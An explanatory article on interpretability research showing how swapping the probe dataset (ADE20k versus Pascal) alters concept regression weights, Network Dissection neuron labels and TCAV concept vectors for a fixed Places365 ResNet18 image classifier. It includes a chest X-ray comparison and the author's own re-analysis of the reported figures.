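# How the choice of probe dataset changes concept-based explanations of a fixed model

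## How a concept-based explanation is made from a model and a labelled dataset

A concept-based explanation describes a trained machine-learning model in ordinary words for the things in its inputs, such as "bed", "sky" or "striped". Researchers have developed these explanations mostly for image classifiers, which turn the pixels of a photograph into a prediction using millions of numerical weights that mean little to a human reader. Saliency maps, an older family of tools, highlight the pixels that mattered for a single prediction, whereas a concept-based explanation names what is in the picture and can cover a whole class of predictions at once. To make one, a researcher runs the trained model on a probe dataset, a collection of images in which people have marked the concepts, and looks for regularities between those marks and the model's behaviour. The probe dataset is usually not the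 data on which the model was trained.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. The model is a ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer image network, trained on the Places365 collection to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The explanation for the prediction "bedroom" is a weighted list of 37 concepts. "Bed" has by far the largest weight, +4.2, followed by "coffee-table" at −1.5, "sky" at +1.3 and "sofa" at −1.3, and the list runs down to "flower" at −0.1. A reader adds up the weights of the concepts that appear in a photograph. A bed, a windowpane and a cushion give 4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 5.4 points in favour of "bedroom", while a sofa, a coffee table and a television count 3.7 points against it. Most of these weights make sense, since sofas and coffee tables belong in living rooms. The weight on "sky" is odder. It may be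 there because bedrooms have windows, but the list gives no way to check.

A list of this kind is a class explanation, and it is made from a model, a probe dataset, a concept vocabulary and a method. The model here is fixed, meaning that its weights do not change while someone explains it. The concept vocabulary is the set of concepts that people have labelled in the probe dataset. An explanation can use only these concepts, so if nobody labelled nightstands, no explanation will mention them. The method calculates the explanation from the labels and the model's outputs.

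In a dataset swap, researchers use one method to explain one fixed model with two or more probe datasets, and the explanations often differ. Such a swap seldom isolates the effect of the images, because the concept vocabulary usually changes with them.

### Broden, ADE20k and Pascal

Most of the probe datasets in this literature descend from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled". Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it in *Network Dissection* by merging five existing image collections: ADE20k, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces (for materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. Labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels, and labels for scenes and textures apply to whole images. A program added one of eleven colour names to every pixel. The team reduced all labels to single English words, so a black pixel originally labelled "left front cat leg" counts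 as "cat", "leg" and "black". They kept each label that had at least ten images, which left 1,197 concepts.

Two parts of Broden matter most for dataset swaps. ADE20k is a collection of about 25,000 pictures of everyday scenes, in which Zhou, Zhao and colleagues outlined objects, their parts and sometimes parts of those parts (*Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, 2016). Pascal comes from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, a benchmark for recognising objects. Later projects added finer labels to its photographs. For instance, *Detect What You Can* (2014) supplied outlines of the body parts of six kinds of animal. Ramaswamy and colleagues used 19,733 images from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. Because the two collections have such different origins, they can be expected to differ in the base rate of each concept, which is the share of images that contain it.

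Researchers use these datasets mostly because labelling new ones is expensive. Some methods need the exact location of every concept in every image. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) notes that few datasets have such labels and that human annotators are expensive and inconsistent. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the availability of concept labels has "almost entirely dictated" which datasets researchers use. On their account, it has mattered little whether the images resemble the model's training images.

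Researchers still use Broden, including to study models other than the scene classifiers it was first used on. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used 148 of its object concepts to study a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures of single objects. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used a repackaged and cropped version and got inconsistent results. The researchers first suspected that their image encoder, SigLIP, could not represent some of the concepts, but when they checked the worst cases by hand, they found that the labels were wrong. They removed 27 concepts and kept 143. The errors may have come from the repackaging rather than from Broden itself.

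Software can now do part of the labelling. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of Network Dissection that uses a segmentation model, a network that outlines objects in pictures, to mark 1,825 concepts automatically. La Rosa and Gilpin let the user type in any list of concepts for such a model to find. The vocabulary then depends less on what annotators have labelled, but somebody still has to choose the images, and the segmentation model adds errors of its own.

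### Concept regression

The "bedroom" list came from the simplest of the three methods. Ramaswamy and colleagues call it their baseline, and "concept regression" describes it well enough. The same group set out the calculation in another paper, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*. For each probe image $x_i$, write down a row $A(x_i)$ of zeros and ones, one entry per concept, with a one wherever the concept is present. Run the model on the same image and record the class it predicts, $\hat{y}_i$. Then find the weights $W_A$ that minimise

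$$\sum_i \text{CrossEntropy}\big(\hat{y}_i,\; W_A^{T} A(x_i)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert W_A \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the usual logistic regression loss, which is small when the weighted concepts give a high probability to the class that the model predicted. The target is the model's prediction, even when it differs from the image's true class. The second term is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by a constant $\lambda_1$. It pushes many weights to exactly zero, so a larger $\lambda_1$ gives a shorter list of concepts. In their main comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the weights on 60% of the probe images, chose the strength of the penalty on another 20%, and kept the rest for testing.

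In one ELUDE experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues grouped the 365 scenes of a Places365 classifier into indoor and outdoor, then used regression to predict the model's output from 112 ADE20k concepts. Only six concepts received a nonzero weight: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. These six reproduced 95.7% of the model's indoor-or-outdoor predictions on ADE20k images. When they split the scenes into 16 groups instead, the concepts reproduced only 46.2% of the predictions, so a concept-based explanation can fail to account for more than half of a model's predictions.

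The regression uses only the concept labels and the model's predictions, not the pixels or anything inside the network, so its weights describe which labels and predictions go together in this particular set of images. A positive weight on "sky" means that, among the probe images and given the other concepts, the model predicted the class more often when an annotator had marked sky. This doesn't establish that the network detects sky when making the prediction.

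Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then compute the class from them, use a method closely related to concept regression. For example, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses a sparse linear layer for the second step. This layer's weights are part of the model and affect every prediction, whereas concept regression fits its weights afterwards to a model that never used them.

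### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, or NetDissect, examines the individual units inside a neural network. The network consists of layers, which are successive stages of calculation, and each layer consists of units (also called neurons), each of which computes one kind of signal. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images when the method appeared in 2017, a unit applies the same small filter at every position in the image. This produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. NetDissect gives each unit a neuron label, the concept whose marked regions best match the places where the unit is active.

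"Active" needs a cut-off. Bau and colleagues ran every image in Broden through the network, collected the activations $a_k$ of unit $k$ at all positions in all images, and chose the threshold $T_k$ such that

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005 .$$

The unit counts as active at the 0.5 per cent of positions where its activation is highest. The threshold $T_k$ depends on both the unit and the probe dataset, so changing the images changes $T_k$ even though the network's weights stay the same. Under this rule, every unit also counts as active somewhere, even if nothing in the probe dataset activates it strongly.

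The next step is to enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture and keep the region above the threshold, a mask $M_k(x)$. Annotators have supplied a second mask, $L_c(x)$, with the pixels that show concept $c$. The score of the pair is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, annotators marked 3,000 pixels as "bed", and 400 pixels belong to both sets. The union has 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. The pixel counts are summed over every image in the dataset that has at least one label of the same category as $c$, so an image with only texture labels does not lower the score of an object concept. Bau and colleagues then give the unit its highest-scoring concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

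An IoU score can be low simply because the mask is much smaller than the concept. A mask that covers 0.5% of the image area cannot score above 0.1 against a concept that covers 5% of it, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept. A unit with a modest score can still be a useful detector. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier with an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane". A simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

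In their 2017 study, Bau and colleagues also showed paid raters the image patches that most activated each unit and asked whether a phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden's vocabulary, because its colours and textures described only a minority of those units well. The method labelled one mid-level unit "crosswalk", although people had described it as "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method "works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit that detects something Broden does not label will score poorly or get the label of the closest concept in Broden.

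Giving each unit a single label also loses information, because a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts and the rule keeps only the best match. Later methods relax this by allowing logical combinations of concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin, for example, search for formulas such as "((Cat OR Dog) AND Brown)". In their main experiment, they label 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, with ADE20k as the probe dataset, so the early work's combination of model and images was still a standard test in 2025.

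The newer labelling methods have mostly changed the measure of agreement and left the logic alone. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the whole family as one formula,

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\; \widehat{\text{sim}}(f, c;\, D_{\text{probe}}),$$

in which $f$ is the unit, $C$ the vocabulary, $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ the similarity measure and $D_{\text{probe}}$ the probe dataset. NetDissect is the case where the similarity is IoU. The label $\hat{c}$ is a function of all four, and a label reported without its dataset is incomplete in the same way as one reported without its unit.

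### TCAV

A network may also represent a concept by a pattern across many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for this case in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In their running example, they test whether stripes matter to a classifier's prediction of "zebra".

The user collects pictures of striped things and, for contrast, a set of random pictures. About 30 images from a search engine can be enough to define a concept, and a labelled dataset such as Broden also works. At a chosen layer, the network turns each picture into a list of activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped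 side.

Next comes the question of whether the prediction depends on that direction. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, from that layer up to the score for class $k$, and let $v_C$ be the CAV. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C ,$$

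the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved a very small step along the CAV. In a layer with only two dimensions, take a CAV of (0.8, 0.6). For a zebra picture with the gradient (0.3, −0.1) the sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, so a step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. For another with the gradient (0.1, −0.4) it is 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.16, and the same step lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of the class with a positive sensitivity:

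$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{n^{+}}{n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures of class $k$ and $n^{+}$ the number of those whose sensitivity is above zero. If 80 zebra pictures out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept makes no consistent difference to the class. The size of each sensitivity plays no role, only its sign.

Any two sets of pictures will yield a direction, even two random sets. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. The striped pictures stay the same in every repeat, so the test does not measure how a different set of striped pictures would change the result.

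Two further measures help to judge a CAV. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a random image with the concept lies further along the CAV than a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, ignoring their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A CAV with a high AUC separates the labelled images well, but other directions may also do so.

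CAVs are still widely used, though people compute them in different ways. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original code defaults to a linear support vector machine, while other implementations use logistic regression or subtract the average activation of the contrast images from that of the concept images. *ConEx* (2026) uses the subtraction method to build a new kind of saliency map. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses CAVs to measure how strongly a classifier responds to a confounder, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data.

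"The dataset" is less clearly defined for TCAV than for the other methods because it includes three sets of images: the concept examples, the contrast images and the pictures of the class. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat the network as fixed and trace all the variation in the score to these inputs. The concept examples and contrast images determine the CAV. The class pictures determine where the method measures the network's sensitivity to the concept, and in the original design they come from the model's own labelled training data. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, found that a CAV can depend strongly on the contrast images, although their choice is rather arbitrary. A researcher who swaps ADE20k for Pascal as the source of concept labels replaces the concept examples and usually the contrast images too, but can keep the same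 class pictures.

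## Class explanations and concept directions under two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained their Places365 model once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, using about 11,800 ADE20k images and 6,100 Pascal images for fitting. They applied concept regression, Network Dissection and the first half of TCAV, which fits the concept activation vectors (CAVs). All three methods gave different results with the two datasets, including the neuron labels from Network Dissection. The model and the methods stayed the same, so the differences must come from the images, their labels or chance in the fitting.

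### Ten scene classes

For the class explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues picked ten scene classes at random and listed the concepts with the largest weights, at most five per list. Four of the ten look like this:

| Scene class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
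| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The ADE20k list for the hockey arena nearly describes one. The Pascal list has only two concepts, and neither has an obvious connection to hockey. Someone who saw only the Pascal list might suspect a fault in the model, but would probably be satisfied if they had seen only the ADE20k list. For the corn field, the ADE20k list has field, plants and sky, as one would expect, while "dog" and "tire" appear only with Pascal.

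Exactly one concept appears in both lists for eight of the ten classes, and none does for the hockey arena or the legislative chamber. The shared concept is usually the object that defines the scene: "bed" for the bedroom, "car" for the auto showroom, "windowpane" for the bow window and "tree" for the tree farm. The corn field's lists share "sky", the conference room's "table", the indoor garage's "bicycle" and the hardware store's "box". A little of the disagreement is only in naming, since the hardware store would have a second shared concept if "shelf" in its ADE20k list and "shelves" in its Pascal list counted as one.

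Different vocabularies may explain more of the difference between the explanations, but not all of it. "Grandstand" is missing from the Pascal list for the hockey arena but appears in the Pascal list for the auto showroom, so Pascal does have the label. Similarly, "microphone" is missing from the Pascal list for the conference room but appears in the one for the legislative chamber. Chairs are common in both datasets, but "chair" is a top concept for the legislative chamber only with ADE20k. In these cases the concept was available, and the regression gave it a smaller weight or none.

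The lists contain only the top few concepts, so one that drops from fifth place to sixth looks the same as one that vanishes. Ramaswamy and colleagues also don't give a measure of agreement for all 365 classes. The fitting sets are small too, averaging 32 images per class for ADE20k and 17 for Pascal, and some classes will have far fewer. *UFO* (2023), which also explains a Places365 ResNet18 with ADE20k, covers only the 20 classes with the most images when it works with all 365, although its stated reason is to save computation. Classes picked at random will include rare ones. The two-item Pascal list for the hockey arena might mean that the model seldom predicted "hockey arena" on Pascal images, in which case the regression would have had very few examples of that class.

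The regression settings may also affect the explanation. The same study's 37-concept list for "bedroom" does not contain "cup", "tapestry" or "lamp", three of the top five concepts in the ADE20k list above. The caption of the 37-concept list doesn't name the probe dataset, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used different penalties in different parts of the study, so the two lists could differ because of the penalty, the dataset or both.

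### Base rates and the look of the images

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations diverge because the two datasets have different distributions. Their clearest example is "dog", which has a base rate of 12.0% in Pascal (about 1,200 images) and 0.5% in ADE20k (about 100). After the split, the ADE20k regression is trained on about 60 dog images across all 365 classes, and the L1 penalty tends to remove weights that so few images support. The Pascal regression is trained on more than 700. If a handful of those show a dog in a field that the model classifies as a corn field, "dog" can get a nonzero weight. This would explain the corn-field lists, though they don't trace the weight back to particular images.

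Some other concepts that appear in only one list also have very different base rates between the datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues name "wall", a top concept for the bow window only with ADE20k, and "pole", a top concept for the hardware store only with Pascal.

The images differ in ways that base rates don't capture. Pascal pictures labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, whereas ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. This fits the two bedroom lists, since lamps, tapestries and blinds are visible when a picture shows the whole room. Pascal's tree farm pictures include people, unlike those in ADE20k. These observations come from a few random images per class, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure it. In their slides, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset with a distribution close to that of the model's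 training data, and collecting more varied probe datasets.

Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, tested the effect of base rates in a toy case with a known answer. They trained a small network to put plain red and green images in one class, and blue and white images in another. All four colours were equally common in training, so red and green should matter equally for the first class. They then kept the model and the four concept names fixed and varied only how many images of each colour the probe dataset contained. When red was missing, most methods gave "red" the wrong importance, and the same happened with green. A user would have concluded that green matters more than red, or the reverse, depending on the probe dataset. Having no images of a colour is an extreme case, but ADE20k has so few images of dogs that it comes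 fairly close.

Piratla and colleagues also repeated the swap of ADE20k and Pascal on a Places365 ResNet18, and this time quantified the change in the class explanations. They used 50 scene classes with at least 20 images in each dataset. They dropped the roughly 300 concepts that are names of scenes and kept about 730. One of their methods resembles the concept regression of Ramaswamy and colleagues. It uses human concept labels as inputs and an L1 penalty, but predicts the model's score for the class instead of the predicted class.

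For each class, Piratla and colleagues ranked the concepts by importance, divided each rank by the number of concepts, and computed how far it moved between ADE20k and Pascal. Averaged over the concepts with nonzero importance, the regression's ranks moved by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is within the range expected if the two rankings were unrelated, in which case a concept at the top or bottom of the ADE20k ranking would move by 0.5 on average and one in the middle by 0.25.

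The 0.41 is only a rough figure, though. An L1 penalty can set many weights to exactly zero, and Piratla and colleagues rank tied concepts alphabetically. If a concept has a nonzero weight with one dataset but a zero weight with the other, its rank with the second therefore depends partly on its first letter.

Piratla and colleagues proposed a remedy called U-ACE. It doesn't need human concept labels, because it uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to score how strongly each concept is present. It also estimates the error in each score and reduces the importance of uncertain concepts, such as those that are rare in the probe dataset. The ranks shifted by 0.19 with U-ACE, compared with 0.32 and 0.33 for two other CLIP-based methods that don't account for these errors. This suggests that much of the original shift comes from concepts for which the probe dataset has too little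 evidence.

However, a method can achieve stability just by shrinking its importance scores, and one that gave every concept zero importance would be perfectly stable but useless. Piratla and colleagues did check U-ACE against the regression on human labels. Over that regression's top 20 concepts, the ranks differed by an average of 0.09 with ADE20k and 0.11 with Pascal, less than for the other methods. But the regression itself moved by 0.41 between the datasets, so it is a doubtful standard for judging U-ACE.

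### Concept directions

For the TCAV part, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the network's penultimate layer, which turns each image into 512 numbers. For each of 32 concepts with a base rate of at least 1%, they trained a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether an image has the concept label, and used the regression's weights as the CAV. The contrast images were therefore all the other images in the same dataset. They did this separately for ADE20k and Pascal, then compared the two vectors for each concept.

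| Concept | AUC in ADE20k (%) | AUC in Pascal (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

The vectors classify images well within their own dataset, with AUCs of around 90%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept are almost at right angles. "Ceiling" has the highest cosine, 0.267, which is still an angle of about 75 degrees. For "sofa", both vectors separate the images very well but are essentially orthogonal. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the average cosine as 0.087 in their table and 0.078 in their text. Their supplement lists all 32 values, which have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably gives the median.

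The two datasets lead to directions that have a little in common, though a cosine of 0.087 is low. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to each other, as *Probing the Probes* points out in its own comparison of CAVs. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. Of the 32 cosines, 29 are positive and 14 exceed 0.088, which is two standard deviations above zero. By chance, only about one would exceed that value.

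Even this comparison is a bit generous, since it assumes that all directions are equally likely. A real network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated concepts could have a cosine well above 0.044. A better test would be to compare the ADE20k vector for "sofa" with the Pascal vectors for other concepts, and see whether its cosine with the Pascal vector for "sofa" is unusually high.

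It would also help to test the ADE20k vector for "sofa" on Pascal images, since the AUCs in the table measure each vector on the dataset that produced it. If the vectors also worked on each other's images, the low cosine would matter less, because the same concept would have several good directions. If they failed, each vector would depend on something particular to its dataset, such as the rooms in which sofas appear.

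Differences in base rates do little to explain why individual concept vectors differ between the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention "chair" as a second example of differing base rates, but its rates are close, at 16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal. Its two vectors are still almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.034, so the difference in base rates is probably not the cause. "Dog", whose base rates differ by a factor of 24, isn't among the 32 concepts.

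Ramaswamy and colleagues also did not compute TCAV scores from these vectors. Different vectors can give the same score, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. For example, the CAVs (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are at right angles. If the gradient of the class score is (0.3, 0.9), the sensitivities are 0.78 and 0.54, which are both positive. If the gradient is (0.9, 0.3), the sensitivities are 0.90 and −0.30, which have opposite signs.

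Only one linear step separates the penultimate layer from the class scores, so the gradient for a class at that layer is the same for every image. All images of the class therefore have the same sensitivity to a given CAV, and the TCAV score for a single CAV must be 0 or 1. If two probe datasets each produced a CAV for "sofa", their TCAV scores for "living room" would either be the same or be 0 for one and 1 for the other.

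Piratla and colleagues compared final TCAV scores, and the ranks moved by 0.41 between ADE20k and Pascal, the same as for the regression. This is the best available evidence that the instability extends to the scores. But they too used the last layer before the class scores, so unless they averaged over several CAVs per concept, many concepts would have tied at 0 or 1 and been ranked alphabetically.

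### The missing control

Ramaswamy and colleagues study one model and one pair of datasets, a limitation they acknowledge and attribute to the shortage of probe datasets. The lack of a control within one dataset is a bigger gap.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not split ADE20k into two halves, fit a vector for "sofa" on each and compare them, so it is hard to tell how much of the divergence behind the cosine of 0.087 comes from the change of dataset. If the two halves gave a cosine of 0.9, almost all of it would come from that change, but if they gave 0.2, most of it would come from an unstable fit. The class explanations were not checked this way either.

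The second possibility is plausible because each vector has 512 weights, while a concept near the 1% threshold has only about 60 positive images in Pascal's fitting set. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that changing only the random contrast images can move a TCAV score from 0.7 in one run to 0.5 in the next.

### Chest X-rays

Few medical datasets allow a swap, because it requires two collections labelled for the same concepts. In dermatology, for example, *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) describes the existing concept labels as sparse and barely standardised, so it harmonises four sources to get a common vocabulary. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits concept explanations on several collections of eye images, but it tests whether repeated runs on the same image agree. With one type of model, agreement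 depended on both the concept and the collection.

*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (Maksudov, Curran and Mileo, 2025) is the closest medical counterpart to the ADE20k and Pascal swap, and it does have a control. The study fits CAVs in an autoencoder, a network that compresses chest X-rays and reconstructs them. An autoencoder is not a classifier, so there are no class explanations to compare. The X-rays came from two large public collections, NIH and CheXpert, and the concepts were diagnoses that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Each vector came from a batch of 500 X-rays, half of them with the condition. The main results are for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, which both collections label, so the vocabulary stays the same in this swap.

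The average cosine similarity was 0.10 between a vector from NIH and one from CheXpert, 0.27 between two vectors from NIH, and 0.22 between two from CheXpert. Comparisons with random vectors gave about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The average cosines within each collection are probably too high. Their standard deviations, 0.24 and 0.26, are about what we would expect if the averages included each vector's cosine with itself, which is always 1. Maksudov and colleagues list ten vectors per average. If they compared ten vectors in this way, leaving out the self-comparisons would lower the averages to about 0.18 for NIH and 0.13 for CheXpert. Two batches from the same collection would then agree only slightly better than two from different collections, and sampling noise would account for most of the gap between 0.10 and perfect agreement.

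Averaging several vectors cancels some of this noise, and the averaged NIH and CheXpert vectors had a cosine of 0.41. One can estimate roughly where more averaging would lead. If the noise in different batches is independent, the cosine without noise is the cosine between collections divided by the geometric mean of the two cosines within them:

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.13}} \approx 0.65 .$$

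This estimate suggests that the two collections produce directions that are clearly related but also clearly different. It is weak evidence because it is based on one condition and a guess about how the averages were calculated. It also doesn't apply to the Places365 model, for which Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted each vector on thousands of images.

Maksudov and colleagues concluded that concept vectors are stable across datasets, and they consider even a similarity of 0.10 very high for a space with so many dimensions. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similarity of 0.087 and concluded that the vectors are very different. The measurements are nearly the same, but the two groups judged them by different standards. Maksudov and colleagues compared theirs with the similarity of random vectors, while Ramaswamy and colleagues compared theirs with the similarity one would hope for between two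 vectors with the same name.

In the X-ray study, Maksudov and colleagues also tested how well the vectors locate disease. They moved the compressed version of an X-ray along a CAV, marked where the reconstruction changed, and compared the marked area with boxes drawn around the disease. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the overlap (IoU) was 0.36 with the averaged NIH vector and 0.22 with the averaged CheXpert vector. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 0.05 with NIH and 0.06 with CheXpert, so neither vector located it well. The boxes appear to come from the NIH collection, which may have given the NIH vectors an advantage.

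## Labels of the same neurons under different probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the penultimate layer of their Places365 model, using ADE20k and Pascal as probe datasets. For 123 of the 512 units, the best-matching concept from each dataset had an IoU above 0.04. About half of these units got very different labels from the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report 60 such units in the main text and 69 in the supplement.

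The supplement lists all 123 pairs of labels. In 24 pairs the two words are identical, and another 30 pairs count as the same or a very similar concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the other 69 radically different. The line between similar and different is a matter of judgement. "Runway" and "airplane" count as similar, as do "person" and "hair", but "car" and "bus" count as different. Reclassifying nine borderline pairs as similar would reduce 69 to 60, which may be how the two numbers arose.

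| Unit | Label with ADE20k | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

Seven of the 123 units get the label "pool table" with ADE20k. With Pascal, the same seven units get the labels "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor". Someone who had used only ADE20k would conclude that the network has several units for pool tables, but nothing in the Pascal results would support that.

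Weak matches explain only a little of the disagreement. Of the 69 units with very different labels, 35 barely passed the threshold, with at least one score below 0.05, but so did 22 of the 54 units whose labels agree. The comparison leaves out the other 389 units, some of which may have a good label with one dataset and none with the other.

### The check for polysemantic units

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, are not the reason for the different labels. If unit 239 responded to both pool tables and horses, both labels could be correct, and each dataset might reveal only the concept it shows more often. To test this, they scored each dataset's label for the 69 units on the other dataset. For unit 239, "horse" has an IoU of 0.011 on ADE20k and "pool table" has an IoU of 0.0 on Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above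 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset.

Most of the seven units that passed are unsurprising. Unit 383, for example, is labeled "bed" with ADE20k and "curtain" with Pascal, but the two objects are found in the same rooms, and their scores on ADE20k are close (0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain").

The low scores of the other 62 units are harder to interpret. The check produced 138 cross-scores, two for each unit, and 74 of them are exactly 0.0. Of the 69 units, 56 have at least one zero, including 18 that have two. A unit that responds weakly to a concept would normally overlap with it a little, so this many zeros suggests a cause other than weak responses.

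Part of the reason is that the two datasets use different names. Nine of the 69 units have the Pascal label "bus", and all nine score 0.0 for it on ADE20k. ADE20k does have buses but calls them "autobus", as the labels of unit 386 show. The Pascal labels "airplane" (four units), "train" (five) and "TV monitor" (seven) also score 0.0 on ADE20k for every unit that has them. The units on which the datasets agree have the ADE20k labels "plane", "railroad train" and "computer" instead. These four Pascal labels cover 25 of the 69 units. For those 25, the check apparently looked for a word that ADE20k doesn't use, so the zero carries no information about the unit.

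Searching for "autobus", ADE20k's name for a bus, might not change the result for unit 257. The unit's best match on ADE20k was "tent", with a score of 0.042, so "autobus" scored at most that, compared with 0.279 for "bus" on Pascal. The unit could still be a bus detector, since units that detect the same thing in both datasets often score much lower on ADE20k. Unit 438, for example, scores 0.235 for "airplane" on Pascal and 0.045 for "plane" on ADE20k, a factor of about five. For unit 257, the factor between "bus" and "autobus" would be at least 6.6, slightly more than for any pair of matching names in the list.

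Rare concepts get low scores for a mechanical reason. If Ramaswamy and colleagues recalculated the activation threshold for each dataset, as the method prescribes, every unit is active on 0.5% of the image area. Suppose that a concept covers a smaller share $p$ of the area. Even if the active region contains every pixel of the concept, the score can't exceed

$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{p}{0.005} .$$

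A concept that covers 0.02% of the area can therefore score at most 0.04, so even a perfect detector could not exceed the threshold. Horses may cover too little of ADE20k to exceed it. Four of the 69 units are labeled "horse" with Pascal, with scores of up to 0.187, but their "horse" scores on ADE20k are all between 0.006 and 0.016.

### Names, missing concepts and real disagreement

The following units illustrate the different cases. The two columns on the right give the cross-scores.

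| Unit | ADE20k label (IoU) | Pascal label (IoU) | Pascal label on ADE20k | ADE20k label on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 223 | house (0.069) | airplane (0.055) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 341 | sea (0.153) | boat (0.076) | 0.014 | 0.0 |
| 184 | cradle (0.046) | cat (0.042) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | 0.011 | 0.0 |
| 185 | chair (0.077) | horse (0.153) | 0.014 | 0.011 |

The zeros for units 223 and 341 probably arise because the two datasets use different names for similar concepts. ADE20k has "plane" where Pascal has "airplane", and another unit is labeled "house" with ADE20k and "building" with Pascal. Unit 223 might respond to both houses and planes, and the check could not have detected this. Similarly, three units labeled "sea" with ADE20k are labeled "water" with Pascal. Unit 341 may therefore have two labels for different parts of the same scene, responding to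 boats and the water around them like unit 337, one of the seven that passed the check.

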